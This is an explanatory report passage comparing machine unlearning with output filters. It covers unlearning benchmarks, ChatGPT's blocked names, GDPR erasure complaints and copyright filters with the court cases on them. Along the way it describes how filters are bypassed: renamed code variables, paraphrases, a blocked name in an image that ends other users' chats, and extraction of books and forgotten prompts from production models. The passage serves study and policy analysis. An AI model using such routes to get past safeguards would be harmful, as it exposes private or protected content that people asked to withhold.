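Here p is the average probability of the right answer. The subscript U stands for the unlearned model, O for the retrained model, and FT for the model before unlearning. R is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if it worked perfectly. In the worst language, R was still about 0.75 with RMU and 0.49 with SimNPO. RMU removed at least 90% of the knowledge in only 18% of the other languages.

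In one example, a model unlearned a fact through Hindi questions written in Latin letters, but the probability of the right answer to the same question in Hindi script fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language did more damage to knowledge the model should keep. With a detector, the developer can instead switch to a better multilingual tool without changing the model.

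### How much a simple filter depends on its model

The simple filter also did badly on TOFU. Pan and Wang gave the models the names of all the forgotten authors and asked whether each question concerned one of them. With 20 authors, Llama-3-8B correctly flagged 50.7% of the questions about them and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the others. Llama-2-7B correctly flagged only 18.0%, whereas GPT-4 had correctly flagged 92.2% in the original study.

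These figures don't show that simple filters fail in general. Pan and Wang used much smaller models than GPT-4, and they applied the filter to the question, while the original TOFU filter checked the answer. Where the filter is applied matters because some TOFU questions describe an author and ask for the name, so the name appears only in the answer.

In *DRAGON*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a stronger model. When they prompted GPT-4o to judge whether WMDP questions would suit a college exam, it flagged 93.1% of the biology questions, 97.5% of the cybersecurity questions and all of the chemistry questions. But they don't report a false alarm rate for this filter. Their TOFU figures for GPT-4o are identical to those Thaker and colleagues published for GPT-4, so the figures may not be a new measurement.

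### Checking the answer against the list

To catch questions that never name the forgotten person, Kim and colleagues check the answer. Their method, CURE, published in September 2025, has four steps:

1. The unchanged model writes a draft answer, which the user doesn't see.
2. A keyword search compares the question and the draft with a store of facts to withhold, called exclusions, and retrieves the closest ones.
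3. A small trained add-on, the corrector, estimates whether the draft reveals any of them.
4. If it does, the corrector rewrites the draft. If not, the user gets the draft as it is.

For the third step, the corrector produces one score for "leak" and one for "no leak", and the system turns the difference z into a probability:

P(leak) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

For example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a z of 1.5 and a probability of about 0.82. The system rewrites the draft if the probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

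The corrector first learned to spot and rewrite leaks from examples, many of them written by GPT-4o. A second stage of training made it less likely to repeat the original wording. For a new request, the developer adds the new facts to the store and doesn't need to retrain the corrector, because it learned to compare a draft with whatever exclusions it receives.

Kim and colleagues tested CURE on requests to forget 20 authors from TOFU. They also had GPT-4o write indirect versions of the questions, such as one about the father of a Taiwanese author known for books on leadership, and judge whether the answers leaked information that should have been forgotten. The last column gives results for questions about authors the model should still know.

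| System | Leaks, direct questions | Leaks, indirect questions | Score on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 98.3% | 15.6% | 0.995 |
| Retrained | 23.8% | 3.6% | – |
| NPO | 8.5% | 3.2% | 0.486 |
| RMU | 4.0% | 14.6% | 0.991 |
| Instruction | 58.5% | 22.4% | 0.865 |
| ECO | 12.8% | 13.9% | 0.980 |
| CURE | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0.995 |

Even the untouched model leaked on only 15.6% of the indirect questions, because many were too vague to identify a single author. RMU and ECO hardly reduced this rate, although both did well on direct questions. CURE cut the rate by more than two thirds and had no effect on answers about other authors. NPO leaked slightly less on indirect questions, but it ruined the model's knowledge of other authors.

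The instruction made indirect leaks more common. It lists names and tells the model to act as if it knows nothing about them, but including the names may have made the model more likely to bring up those people.

CURE leaks far less than the retrained model on direct questions, so it doesn't imitate one. Kim and colleagues say this is deliberate, because a retrained model guesses some facts correctly and they want to block those answers too. On WMDP's biology questions, 97.4% of CURE's corrected answers were valid choices, but only 0.08% were right. A score below chance is a sign of suppression, and an instruction to answer wrongly can produce one too. CURE has an advantage on TOFU, since its training used other authors from the same benchmark.

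DRAGON returns to checking the question, but responds with instructions for reasoning about it. For private people, its detector looks for the person's name, compares the question with stored rewordings and runs a trained classifier. If the detector finds a match, a second language model writes reasoning steps for that question, which the main model receives along with a relevant policy. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 73.1% to 26.2%, while the general score stayed at 68.0%. Without the reasoning steps, the biology score was 32.9%. The weapons detector flagged only 0.8% of questions on general subjects, but Wang and colleagues had used questions from the same collection as harmless examples in training. It flagged 11% of short factual questions from an unrelated test.

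### What a growing list costs

The extra delay is small for most users. With ICCU on Llama-3-8B, the checks took an average of 45 milliseconds for a general question and 116 to 204 for a hazardous one. The first check compares the question with every centroid, but these comparisons are quick, and the model never reads more than three rules however long the list gets. CURE made answers on TOFU take 1.32 times as long on average, slightly less than ECO's 1.38. CURE also has to finish its draft before checking it, so a chatbot can't show the answer word by word as the model writes it. DRAGON delays flagged questions the most. On TOFU, an answer took about 670 milliseconds with the reasoning steps and about 43 without them. Wang and colleagues describe scaling to millions of rules as an open challenge.

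Over-refusal is harder to control, because each deletion request can make the system refuse questions unrelated to the person who filed it, and the developer can't easily notice when this happens. But if the rules are readable, someone can find the rule behind a complaint and rewrite it, which is impossible with a change to the weights. If a request is later overturned, for instance by a court, the developer can delete its rule, and the model can then give the old answers again.

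The list creates a secret of its own. A rule that keeps a model from discussing Orrell has to identify Orrell, so anyone who obtains the list learns who asked for deletion and roughly what they wanted withheld. The three methods store different amounts:

| Method | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|
| ICCU | Readable rules and the average vector of each group |
| DRAGON | Reworded questions or their vectors, and people's names, but no answers |
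| CURE | Complete question-and-answer pairs |

CURE's store is the most dangerous to have stolen, because it contains the forgotten facts in plain language and a thief could read them without the model. Wang and colleagues leave out the answers to limit the harm from a breach, but still say the store must be "highly trustworthy and carefully controlled".

Pan and Wang say ICCU is privacy-friendly because nobody can recover the original data from the rules and centroids, but they don't test this. In the experiment with 20 requests, each centroid is the average of only about five questions, probably about the same author, so it may still reveal a lot about their content.

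A developer who edits the weights needs the forget set only during training and can delete it afterwards, but one who relies on a list of refusal rules has to keep some record of every deletion request for as long as the model is in use.

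## Names that ChatGPT would not print, and the right to erasure

In late 2024, users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT discovered by accident that it would not write certain people's names. On November 26, someone on Reddit asked why it broke on "David Mayer". Over the following weekend, many others tried to make it write the name, and each time it replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat.

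### Six names

Reporters and users soon found more names. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) adds Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Within days OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names still caused the error.

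OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". It gave a similar explanation to the *New York Times*, in a report that Deccan Herald carried as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, and added that the tool had flagged the name to protect privacy. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy", but would not comment on individual cases, so OpenAI did not explain why it kept blocking other names.

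Some of the people who probably prompted the blocks had complained about ChatGPT, and others had not:

| Name | Probable person | Known complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the misconduct |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor and Fox News commentator | Wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him, but did not sue |
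| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote in 2023 about using European privacy law to delete ChatGPT's data on him |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None, and he says he never asked for a block |
| David Faber | News anchor at CNBC | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear, as many people have this name | None known |

The evidence is strongest for Hood. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI settled his threatened lawsuit in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and the outlet's reporters noticed a few months later that ChatGPT broke when his name came up. Ars Technica inferred that the other names were also on the list because of complaints about false statements. Techdirt, in *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, objected that this was the same speculation everyone else offered. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that OpenAI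 knew of the reporting and had not disputed it.

Techdirt's argument is the stronger one for most of the names. Turley says OpenAI never contacted him, and nobody has found a complaint by Zittrain or Faber. A complaint also wasn't enough to get a name blocked, since ChatGPT still printed the name of Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. The names of other writers cited in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit caused no error, which weakens another theory, that the blocks were related to the lawsuit because it cites work by both law professors.

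### Where the block was

OpenAI hasn't described the mechanism, so it can only be inferred. Ars Technica reported that the names caused no error in OpenAI's programming interface or in its test site for developers. If these ran the same models as ChatGPT, the models could still write the names, and the block must have been in the software around them.

The form of the refusal also suggests a filter. Every user got the same error message and the session ended, whereas a model that declines a question usually words its refusal to suit the question, and the user can go on chatting. The quick fix for the name "David Mayer" is also consistent with a list of blocked names.

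The filter seems to have checked ChatGPT's answers. 404 Media reported that the error occurred even when the user typed the name only in reverse, which a simple search of the user's message would have missed. A filter on answers alone could also explain why typing the name normally ended the chat, because ChatGPT would often repeat the name in its reply.

Ars Technica calls the filter "hard-coded", meaning that somebody wrote the names into it by hand. But OpenAI said that a tool flagged Mayer's name, so it is also possible that an automatic process adds names to the list. Either way, this was an output filter of the simplest kind, similar to the keyword matching that did so well on invented authors.

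The filter did not remove the false stories from the model. Anyone who asked about Hood through another company's app built on OpenAI's programming interface could still have received the accusation he complained about. In ChatGPT itself, the block on Turley lasted at least until April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, tested his name and got the same error.

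### What Article 17 requires

Many users assumed that the blocks were meant to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, because Scorza had written about deletion under European law and OpenAI spoke of privacy. Article 17 requires a company to erase a person's data without undue delay if the person asks and one of several grounds applies. These grounds include that the company no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, or that the person has withdrawn consent. Exceptions include freedom of expression, other legal duties and some kinds of research.

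Bogen and colleagues point out that there is still debate over whether Article 17 also covers any model trained on the data. Unlearning researchers often assume that it does.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the weights contain personal data at all. Techdirt finds Scorza's idea of a deletion request odd, because ChatGPT isn't a database with an entry about him. But models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, so they retain some information about the people in it. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous. It told regulators to decide case by case, based on how likely it is that someone could obtain personal data from the model. By that test, a filter on one website does little to make a model anonymous if other people can use the model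 without the filter.

The other part is how much effort the law can demand. Bogen and colleagues consider it an extreme reading of Article 17 that a company must delete a whole model because one person asks. A company could instead collect requests and retrain once for all of them, but it would have to decide which data to leave out. If someone wants their pictures removed from an image generator, for example, it is unclear whether that includes family photographs, or a stranger's photograph with that person in the background. The French regulator, the CNIL, accepts filters on a model's output in its guidance where retraining would be disproportionate.

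The best legal argument for suppression comes from a ruling on search engines. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that when someone has a right to the removal of links, Google must keep those links out of the results that people in EU countries see when they search for the person's name. As Bogen and colleagues read the ruling, it does not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its underlying storage. The suppression also does not have to be perfect, because the court accepted measures that "seriously discourage" users from reaching the links through such a search. Bogen and colleagues expect a similar test of reasonable effort for AI, based on how hard it is to extract the suppressed information.

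This comparison supports a much narrower filter than the one in ChatGPT. Google hides particular links and still shows everything else about a person, whereas ChatGPT would not write any sentence containing Hood's name. Responsibility for the content also differs, because Google's results point to pages that other people wrote, while ChatGPT itself produced the story about Hood's imprisonment.

### noyb's complaints

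On April 29, 2024, seven months before users noticed the blocked names, the Austrian privacy group noyb announced a complaint to the Austrian regulator about this kind of blocking in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024). The complaint was on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Fortune (2024) identified him as noyb's founder, Max Schrems, who confirmed this. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for Schrems, and he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it.

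According to noyb, OpenAI refused, saying it could not correct the data. It could block data on prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking all information about him. This limit may explain why ChatGPT later ended whole chats over a name. It applied to OpenAI's tools in 2024, but not to all filters. CURE, which compares each draft answer with stored facts, can withhold one fact about a person and leave the rest.

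The complaint relies more on accuracy than on erasure. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, Article 16 gives people a right to have errors corrected, and Article 15 gives them a right to see what a company holds about them. A block satisfies none of these, because it doesn't supply the right date or show Schrems where the wrong one came from. noyb argues that a company may not use a system to produce data about people if the results can't be accurate. That would have ruled out most chatbots of the time, since all of them sometimes made things up about people.

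noyb's second complaint, announced in *AI hallucinations* (noyb, 2025) on March 20, 2025, concerns a more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb acknowledged that his earlier searches that day, including one for his brother's name, could have influenced the answer.

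By the time noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about a person and no longer told the story. noyb argues that this isn't enough. One of its lawyers said companies cannot "hide" false information from users while still processing it internally, and noyb holds that the GDPR applies to internal data as much as to data a company shares. If regulators accept this argument, no output filter could satisfy a request for erasure or correction.

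Presumably no training text described Holmen as a murderer, so there was no document to leave out. The model probably combined a few true details with a familiar kind of news story, which weakens the assumption that the false story is stored somewhere. noyb suggests that only retraining the entire model could give him certainty, but a model retrained on less information about him might still generate a false accusation. Lawyers also disagree about what the law covers here. Jansen and Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), argue that an invented statement's status as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen appears factual because it includes real names and places.

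noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. Fine-tuning may itself only suppress an answer, as earlier sections described, so this remedy could leave the model in the state noyb objects to. The web search did more for Holmen. It gives the model current text about a person to work from, which makes a true answer more likely without removing anything from the weights.

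A block and a retrained model therefore solve different problems:

| What the person wants | Name block in ChatGPT | Retraining without the person's data |
|---|---|---|
| Users don't see a true but private fact | Works in ChatGPT if the answer contains the name | Likely to work, unless the model infers the fact or finds it online |
| Users don't see an invented story | Works in ChatGPT if the answer contains the name | No guarantee, because the model can invent another |
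| Users see the correct fact instead | No | No |
| The model no longer contains the data | No | Yes, if the company finds every copy |

### No ruling yet

Regulators have not decided whether blocking is enough. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the first complaint alone. By January 2025 the complaint was with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, where it was still pending at the end of that year. According to noyb's log of the second complaint, the Irish regulator took over that case too, and Jansen and Meyerdierks reported in October 2026 that the regulator was still handling it.

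An Italian case also ended without an answer. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. According to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because Ireland had become responsible for overseeing OpenAI. The court did not rule that the company's practices were lawful.

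A smaller Irish case, which the Data Protection Commission (2026) settled without a ruling, shows what a complainant can currently get. An AI company told the person that it had not found their email address in its training data, and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. The regulator asked whether the person was satisfied, received no reply, and treated the complaint as resolved. Unlike the filter in the ChatGPT episode, this one applies to training data. It keeps information out of the next model, so it leads to real removal in time, but it doesn't change models already in use. The case also doesn't show that the regulator would have accepted such a promise if the person had objected.

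In September 2026 the same regulator published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report on five years of supervising AI. It has a section on the right to object to the use of one's data, but none on erasure.

OpenAI has adopted suppression as its policy. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, as it stood in June 2026, the company treats requests for "erasure" and for the "right to be forgotten" as requests to stop information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, and does not promise to change a model. Its brochure *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* similarly offers to remove personal data "from model outputs".

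Applicants must prove their identity, link to chats in which the information appears, and explain why it is inaccurate, excessive or out of date. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering, for instance, whether the person has a public role, how old the information is, and whether it concerns health, religion or a criminal conviction. It relies on applicants' evidence and says it can't investigate disputed facts itself. This could be difficult for someone like Holmen, who would have to prove that a crime never happened.

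The policy resembles the one for search engines. Its focus on responses has a practical advantage, because only a control on the answer covers both the model's weights and the web. ChatGPT can now look people up online, so even a model with no trace of someone in its weights could find the information and repeat it.

### The costs of a list of names

A filter that matches names can't tell one David Mayer from another. Ars Technica guessed that hundreds or thousands of people share the name, and gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes one of them. One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already suffered from this kind of matching because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. His family told the *New York Times* that the confusion had disrupted his travel, frozen his payments and blocked his letters until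 he died in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether the watch list had anything to do with its own block.

The filter also withholds true and useful information about the intended person. Hood is an elected official who exposed corporate misconduct, and ChatGPT could no longer say so. Turley, who had publicly complained about the false accusation, also objected to the remedy. He called it chilling for academics to be falsely named and then "effectively erased".

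Such a filter misses any answer that identifies someone without the name. A sentence about "the Australian mayor who went to prison for bribery" would repeat the false claim about Hood without containing a blocked name. Most people who could damage Hood's reputation would start from his name, so the block in ChatGPT probably still prevented much of the damage. A name filter would do less for a patient whose neighbours could recognise them from their condition and home town.

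Because a blocked name ends any conversation it appears in, strangers can use one to interfere with other people's sessions. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a picture containing the name "David Mayer" could stop ChatGPT without the user understanding why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner might also use a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

The block drew attention to the people it was supposed to protect. Users collected the names within days, newspapers printed them, and reporters then retold the false accusations against Hood and Turley to explain why they might be on the list. The Independent noted that some users recognised the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws more attention to it. Retraining a model to refuse doesn't avoid the problem. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* reported in September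 2026 that outsiders can use trained refusals to identify what a model was meant to forget.

A less conspicuous reply would have protected some of these people better. If ChatGPT said it had no information about a private person, the reply would seem ordinary, because it has none about most private people. The same reply about a television anchor would reveal the block almost as clearly as an error message.

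## Filters that stop a model repeating copyrighted text

Developers also use filters to stop a model repeating copyrighted text it has memorised. ChatGPT's name filter stopped any answer that contained one of a few particular names, whereas a copyright filter looks for long passages that match a stored collection of text, so the model can still discuss a book but can't recite it.

### Copilot's matching option

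GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, was trained on billions of lines of public code and sometimes repeats a stretch of it. A programmer who uses the repeated code may unknowingly break its licence. In June 2022 GitHub introduced an option to block suggestions in which 150 or more characters match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022).

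According to GitHub (2023), the filter compares each suggestion and the code around it with an index of all the public code on GitHub. Users can also choose to see the match and every repository that contains it, which can be more useful than a block because the programmer can check the licence. GitHub's *Find matching code* notes that some Copilot products can't block matches and only show these references.

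In English prose, 150 characters is about 25 words. A much lower limit would block routine code, and a higher one would let more copied text through.

### Checking each word against a compact index

GitHub had not published exactly how its filter worked, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one of their own. The simplest design waits for the finished answer and discards it if it matches the training text. But a model that has memorised a passage very well may write the same answer every time, and the user gets nothing. Their method, MemFree, instead acts while the model is writing. For each new token, or word fragment, it takes three steps:

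1. The model proposes its most probable next token.
2. The filter joins this token to the nine before it and looks up the ten-token sequence in an index of the training text.
3. If the sequence is in the index, the filter sets the token's probability to zero, and the model uses its next choice.

The filter needs to check only the sequence that ends in the new token, because it has already checked the earlier ones.

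Suppose the index covers the invented line "The grey cat slept on the warm stone", and the filter blocks runs of four words instead of ten tokens. After "The grey cat", the word "slept" would complete a stored run, so the model writes "dozed" instead. It can then write "on the warm", but "stone" would complete another stored run, so it writes "step". The output is "The grey cat dozed on the warm step". No four words in a row match the original, but anyone who knows the original would recognise it.

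The training text in the experiments was about 800 gigabytes long, too much to search at every word. Ippolito and colleagues therefore used a Bloom filter, a compact index that records which sequences occur without storing their text. It starts as a row of m bits, all set to 0. To store a sequence, k different formulas each turn it into a position in the row, and the program sets those k bits to 1. To look up a sequence, the program calculates its k positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the index has never stored the sequence. If all are 1, it probably has, but other sequences may have set the same bits. With N stored sequences, the probability of such a false alarm is about

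p = (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

Take a row of 16 bits and two formulas. "The cat sat" sets bits 3 and 11, and "a dog slept" sets bits 6 and 14. If "two birds sang" happens to lead to bits 3 and 14, the program wrongly reports it as stored. The formula puts the chance of this at about 5%. A developer who wants a particular false-alarm rate can work backwards to the size of the index:

m = −N · ln(p) ÷ (ln 2)²

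k = (m/N) · ln 2

For a rate of 1%, this gives about 9.6 bits per sequence and seven formulas (k is rounded up), however long the sequences are. Ippolito and colleagues stored only the sequences that occur at least ten times, which a model is most likely to memorise. This took 1.6 gigabytes, whereas storing every sequence would have taken 40.5. Ten thousand lookups took about 50 milliseconds.

A thief could use such an index only to check guesses about what it contains, whereas CURE stores its withheld facts in plain language. Developers can add sequences to the index at any time, but they can't delete one, because clearing its bits might erase others. If a publisher later licenses its books, the developer has to build a new index without them.

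### What exact matching misses

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training text is public. The largest model repeated more than 12,000 test passages word for word without the filter, but only four with it. Those four had occurred too rarely in the training text to be in the index.

The filter did much less to stop close paraphrases. Most 50-token continuations needed fewer than five changes to get past it, and the model sometimes swapped a word for a synonym or misspelled it. Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity to the original with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for shared words and phrases, and counted anything above 0.75 as copied. With the filter on, average similarity was still around 0.6.

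Copilot's own filter had the same weakness. It blocked a famous function from the video game *Quake*, but let through the same function with different variable names. Copilot's output also got past the filter when nobody was trying to evade it, because the output had different capitalisation or small mistakes. GPT-3, which had no such filter in these tests, closely continued 30 of 42 open-source licences when prompted with their original wording, and between 13 and 25 when prompted with restyled versions. A filter that looks for exact matches would have missed many of the restyled copies.

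These results are from 2022, and Copilot has changed since. But GitHub had already stated in its documentation at the time that the filter caught near matches, and it describes the filter in much the same way today, so that description isn't evidence that the problem has been fixed.

Exact matching also blocks text that anyone may use, such as "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974", the name of an American law. Ippolito and colleagues found this example when they checked how often the correct answers to standard tests contained a sequence in their index. In a collection of summaries of scientific papers, 86.8% had at least one match, which they attribute to similar documents in the training text. But only 1.38% of the individual sequences matched, and 1% would match by chance. At that rate, a summary with 200 sequences has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, so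 most of these matches were probably accidental. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make the index only 50% larger.

Russian is harder to filter, since 42.9% of the sequences in one test matched. GPT-Neo's vocabulary was designed for English and splits Russian words into many fragments, so ten tokens may cover only a few common words. A developer could require longer matches for such languages, but the filter might then miss shorter copied passages.

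### How much commercial models still repeat

Commercial chatbots combine filters with training that teaches the model to refuse. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in August and September 2025. The amount of a copyrighted book the researchers could recover ranged from almost nothing to nearly all of it, and was 10% or less in most experiments. The settings differed from model to model, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

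Ahmed and colleagues counted only long, nearly exact passages, because short ones are weak evidence of memorisation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. A model has memorised a text if its weights contain the text in some form, and researchers extract the text if they get the model to write it out. Neither memorisation nor extraction necessarily means that people could read the output instead of buying the book, which is a separate question for the courts.

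Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper, which reported that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. That figure counts any run of five words that also appears somewhere in the book. The researchers generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" could easily match by chance. Cooper adds that the prompts may have revealed some of the wording, and that the paper lacks the control experiments needed to estimate how many matches were false.

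Cooper also worked on the study of the four commercial models and has published competing measures, so the review is not neutral. The objection about length is still convincing. Repeating the count on a book published after the models were trained would show how much of the figure comes from ordinary English. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, some hundreds of words long, are evidence of memorisation, and finds it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more. The note appeared because people preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the disputed figures.

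A filter can reasonably flag much shorter matches than a researcher should count as memorised. If MemFree wrongly flags a ten-token match, the model changes one word, but if a researcher wrongly counts a five-word match as memorised, a court may get a badly inflated estimate of the copying.

### What courts have made of filters

Two American cases and one German case involve a model that may hold protected text and a company that must keep it from users:

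| Case | Works | Outcome | Consequence for filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord v. Anthropic*, January 2025 | Song lyrics | Agreement on one issue | Anthropic must keep its guardrails |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Books | Training was fair use | The filter supported Anthropic's defence |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, November 2025 | Nine song lyrics | Infringement in the weights and the answers | A filter can help only with the answers |

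In *Bartz*, a group of authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. American law permits some copying as "fair use", which courts judge by four factors, including how much someone copied and how the copying affects sales. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that training on the books was fair. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, it helped Anthropic that the authors didn't allege that any of Claude's answers infringed their rights, and that Anthropic used software to keep infringing text from reaching users.

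The filter is relevant to how much Anthropic copied. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge Alsup held that the relevant amount is how much the company made accessible to the public, not how much it used internally. On this reasoning, a model may store a whole book as long as almost none of it reaches the public.

The law firm Wiggin and Dana points out that the ruling leaves a gap, because the authors did not challenge what the model writes before the filter acts. If Claude writes out a copyrighted page and the software then discards it, the system has made a copy that no user sees, and the court didn't have to decide whether that copy is lawful. The authors also didn't dispute that the filter worked. Less than two months after the ruling, Ahmed and colleagues began tests that recovered nearly complete books from one of Anthropic's models, so future plaintiffs have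 more evidence.

*Kadrey v. Meta*, another American case from 2025, depended partly on how little text the plaintiffs could recover from Meta's Llama models. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the finding that an expert could extract no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the models. The American court treated repetition as a risk to book sales and did not consider whether the weights are themselves a copy. Cooper reports that researchers have since recovered an entire novel by another author from one Llama model. A model may memorise one book thoroughly and another hardly at all, so the finding about the plaintiffs' books may still be right.

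Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023 and asked the court to restrain the company while the lawsuit continued. That request led to the agreement in *Concord*. In the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order* (2025), Anthropic promised to maintain its existing guardrails and to apply guardrails consistently to the input and output of new models. Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement, according to PPC Land's *Concord Music and Anthropic reach partial agreement in copyright infringement case*. The agreement settled only one part of the publishers' request and is not an admission of liability, according to a clause quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools*.

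The agreement therefore shows that rights holders may accept suppression as a temporary measure, but not that a filter makes a model lawful. In March 2025 Lee dismissed some of the publishers' claims but let them refile. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers had not shown that Anthropic's users generated copies of the lyrics.

### A copy in the weights

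The Munich court, by contrast, concluded that song lyrics were in the weights of OpenAI's models and that this made the models themselves copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI because its models repeated lyrics almost word for word. OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and don't store particular texts. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* explains that the court compared the models' output with the lyrics and found them too similar, given their length, for coincidence.

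OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for the output because they had written the prompts, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. The court disagreed and found infringement in both the model and the answers. It ordered OpenAI to stop and left damages for later, as TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports. The European Audiovisual Observatory says the court considered the exception for text and data mining, which allows some automated analysis of protected works, clearly inapplicable.

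A filter could stop a model from giving infringing answers, but the copy of the text in its weights would remain. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that removing material from a trained model is difficult, but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird suggests that OpenAI may need to combine filters with licences or retraining.

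A good filter would still matter in such a case, because the court relied on ChatGPT's outputs to conclude that the model's weights contained the nine lyrics. If ChatGPT had reliably blocked them, the legal position would be the same, but GEMA would have found memorisation much harder to prove and might not have sued.

The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported on July 31 that the appeal was still open. On that day GEMA also won most of its case against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. The same Munich court barred Suno from reproducing certain works or training on them without permission, and an output filter can't satisfy the ban on training. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, but *KI-Urteil* reports that payments are not finally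 settled and that this ruling can also be appealed.

### Why no filter can decide what infringes

Bogen and colleagues doubt that any program could reliably identify infringing answers. Copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts or ideas in it, but it also covers inexact copies. American courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, and the answer depends on the work. A colour scheme may be important in one picture and irrelevant in another. A program that recognises imitations of one drawing of Mickey Mouse may therefore miss imitations of a different drawing.

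Whether a copy is lawful also depends on its purpose. A parody may use material that an advertisement may not, and a filter usually can't determine what the user will do with the answer. Bogen and colleagues point out that even judges struggle to tell lawful uses from unlawful ones.

Limits such as 150 characters or ten tokens are easier to apply than copyright law because they measure something much simpler. They block the name of a statute, which nobody owns, but allow a chapter in which the model has changed a word in every sentence. A broader filter that catches such rewriting would also block more lawful summaries and quotations.

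Bogen and colleagues' point that a filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to block him applies here too, but its seriousness depends on the filter. A developer needs access to a book only once to build a Bloom filter, which then keeps only scattered bits. The filter stores far less of the book than a model that can recite it, but it recognises only exact sequences. To catch paraphrases or new drawings, a filter has to store something about meaning or appearance, which brings it closer to holding the work itself.

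American law may allow a developer to keep an index of copyrighted text if its only function is to prevent copying. Ahmed and colleagues mention an earlier case in which Google's copying of books to build a search index was fair use because the copies served a new function, and a developer could make a similar argument. Keeping the index would still not satisfy a rights holder who wants every trace of a work deleted.

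### When an imperfect filter is enough

Bogen and colleagues don't rule out filters. They expect a test of reasonable effort to apply outside privacy law too, and think that requiring perfect guarantees may be an undue burden in some areas of law.

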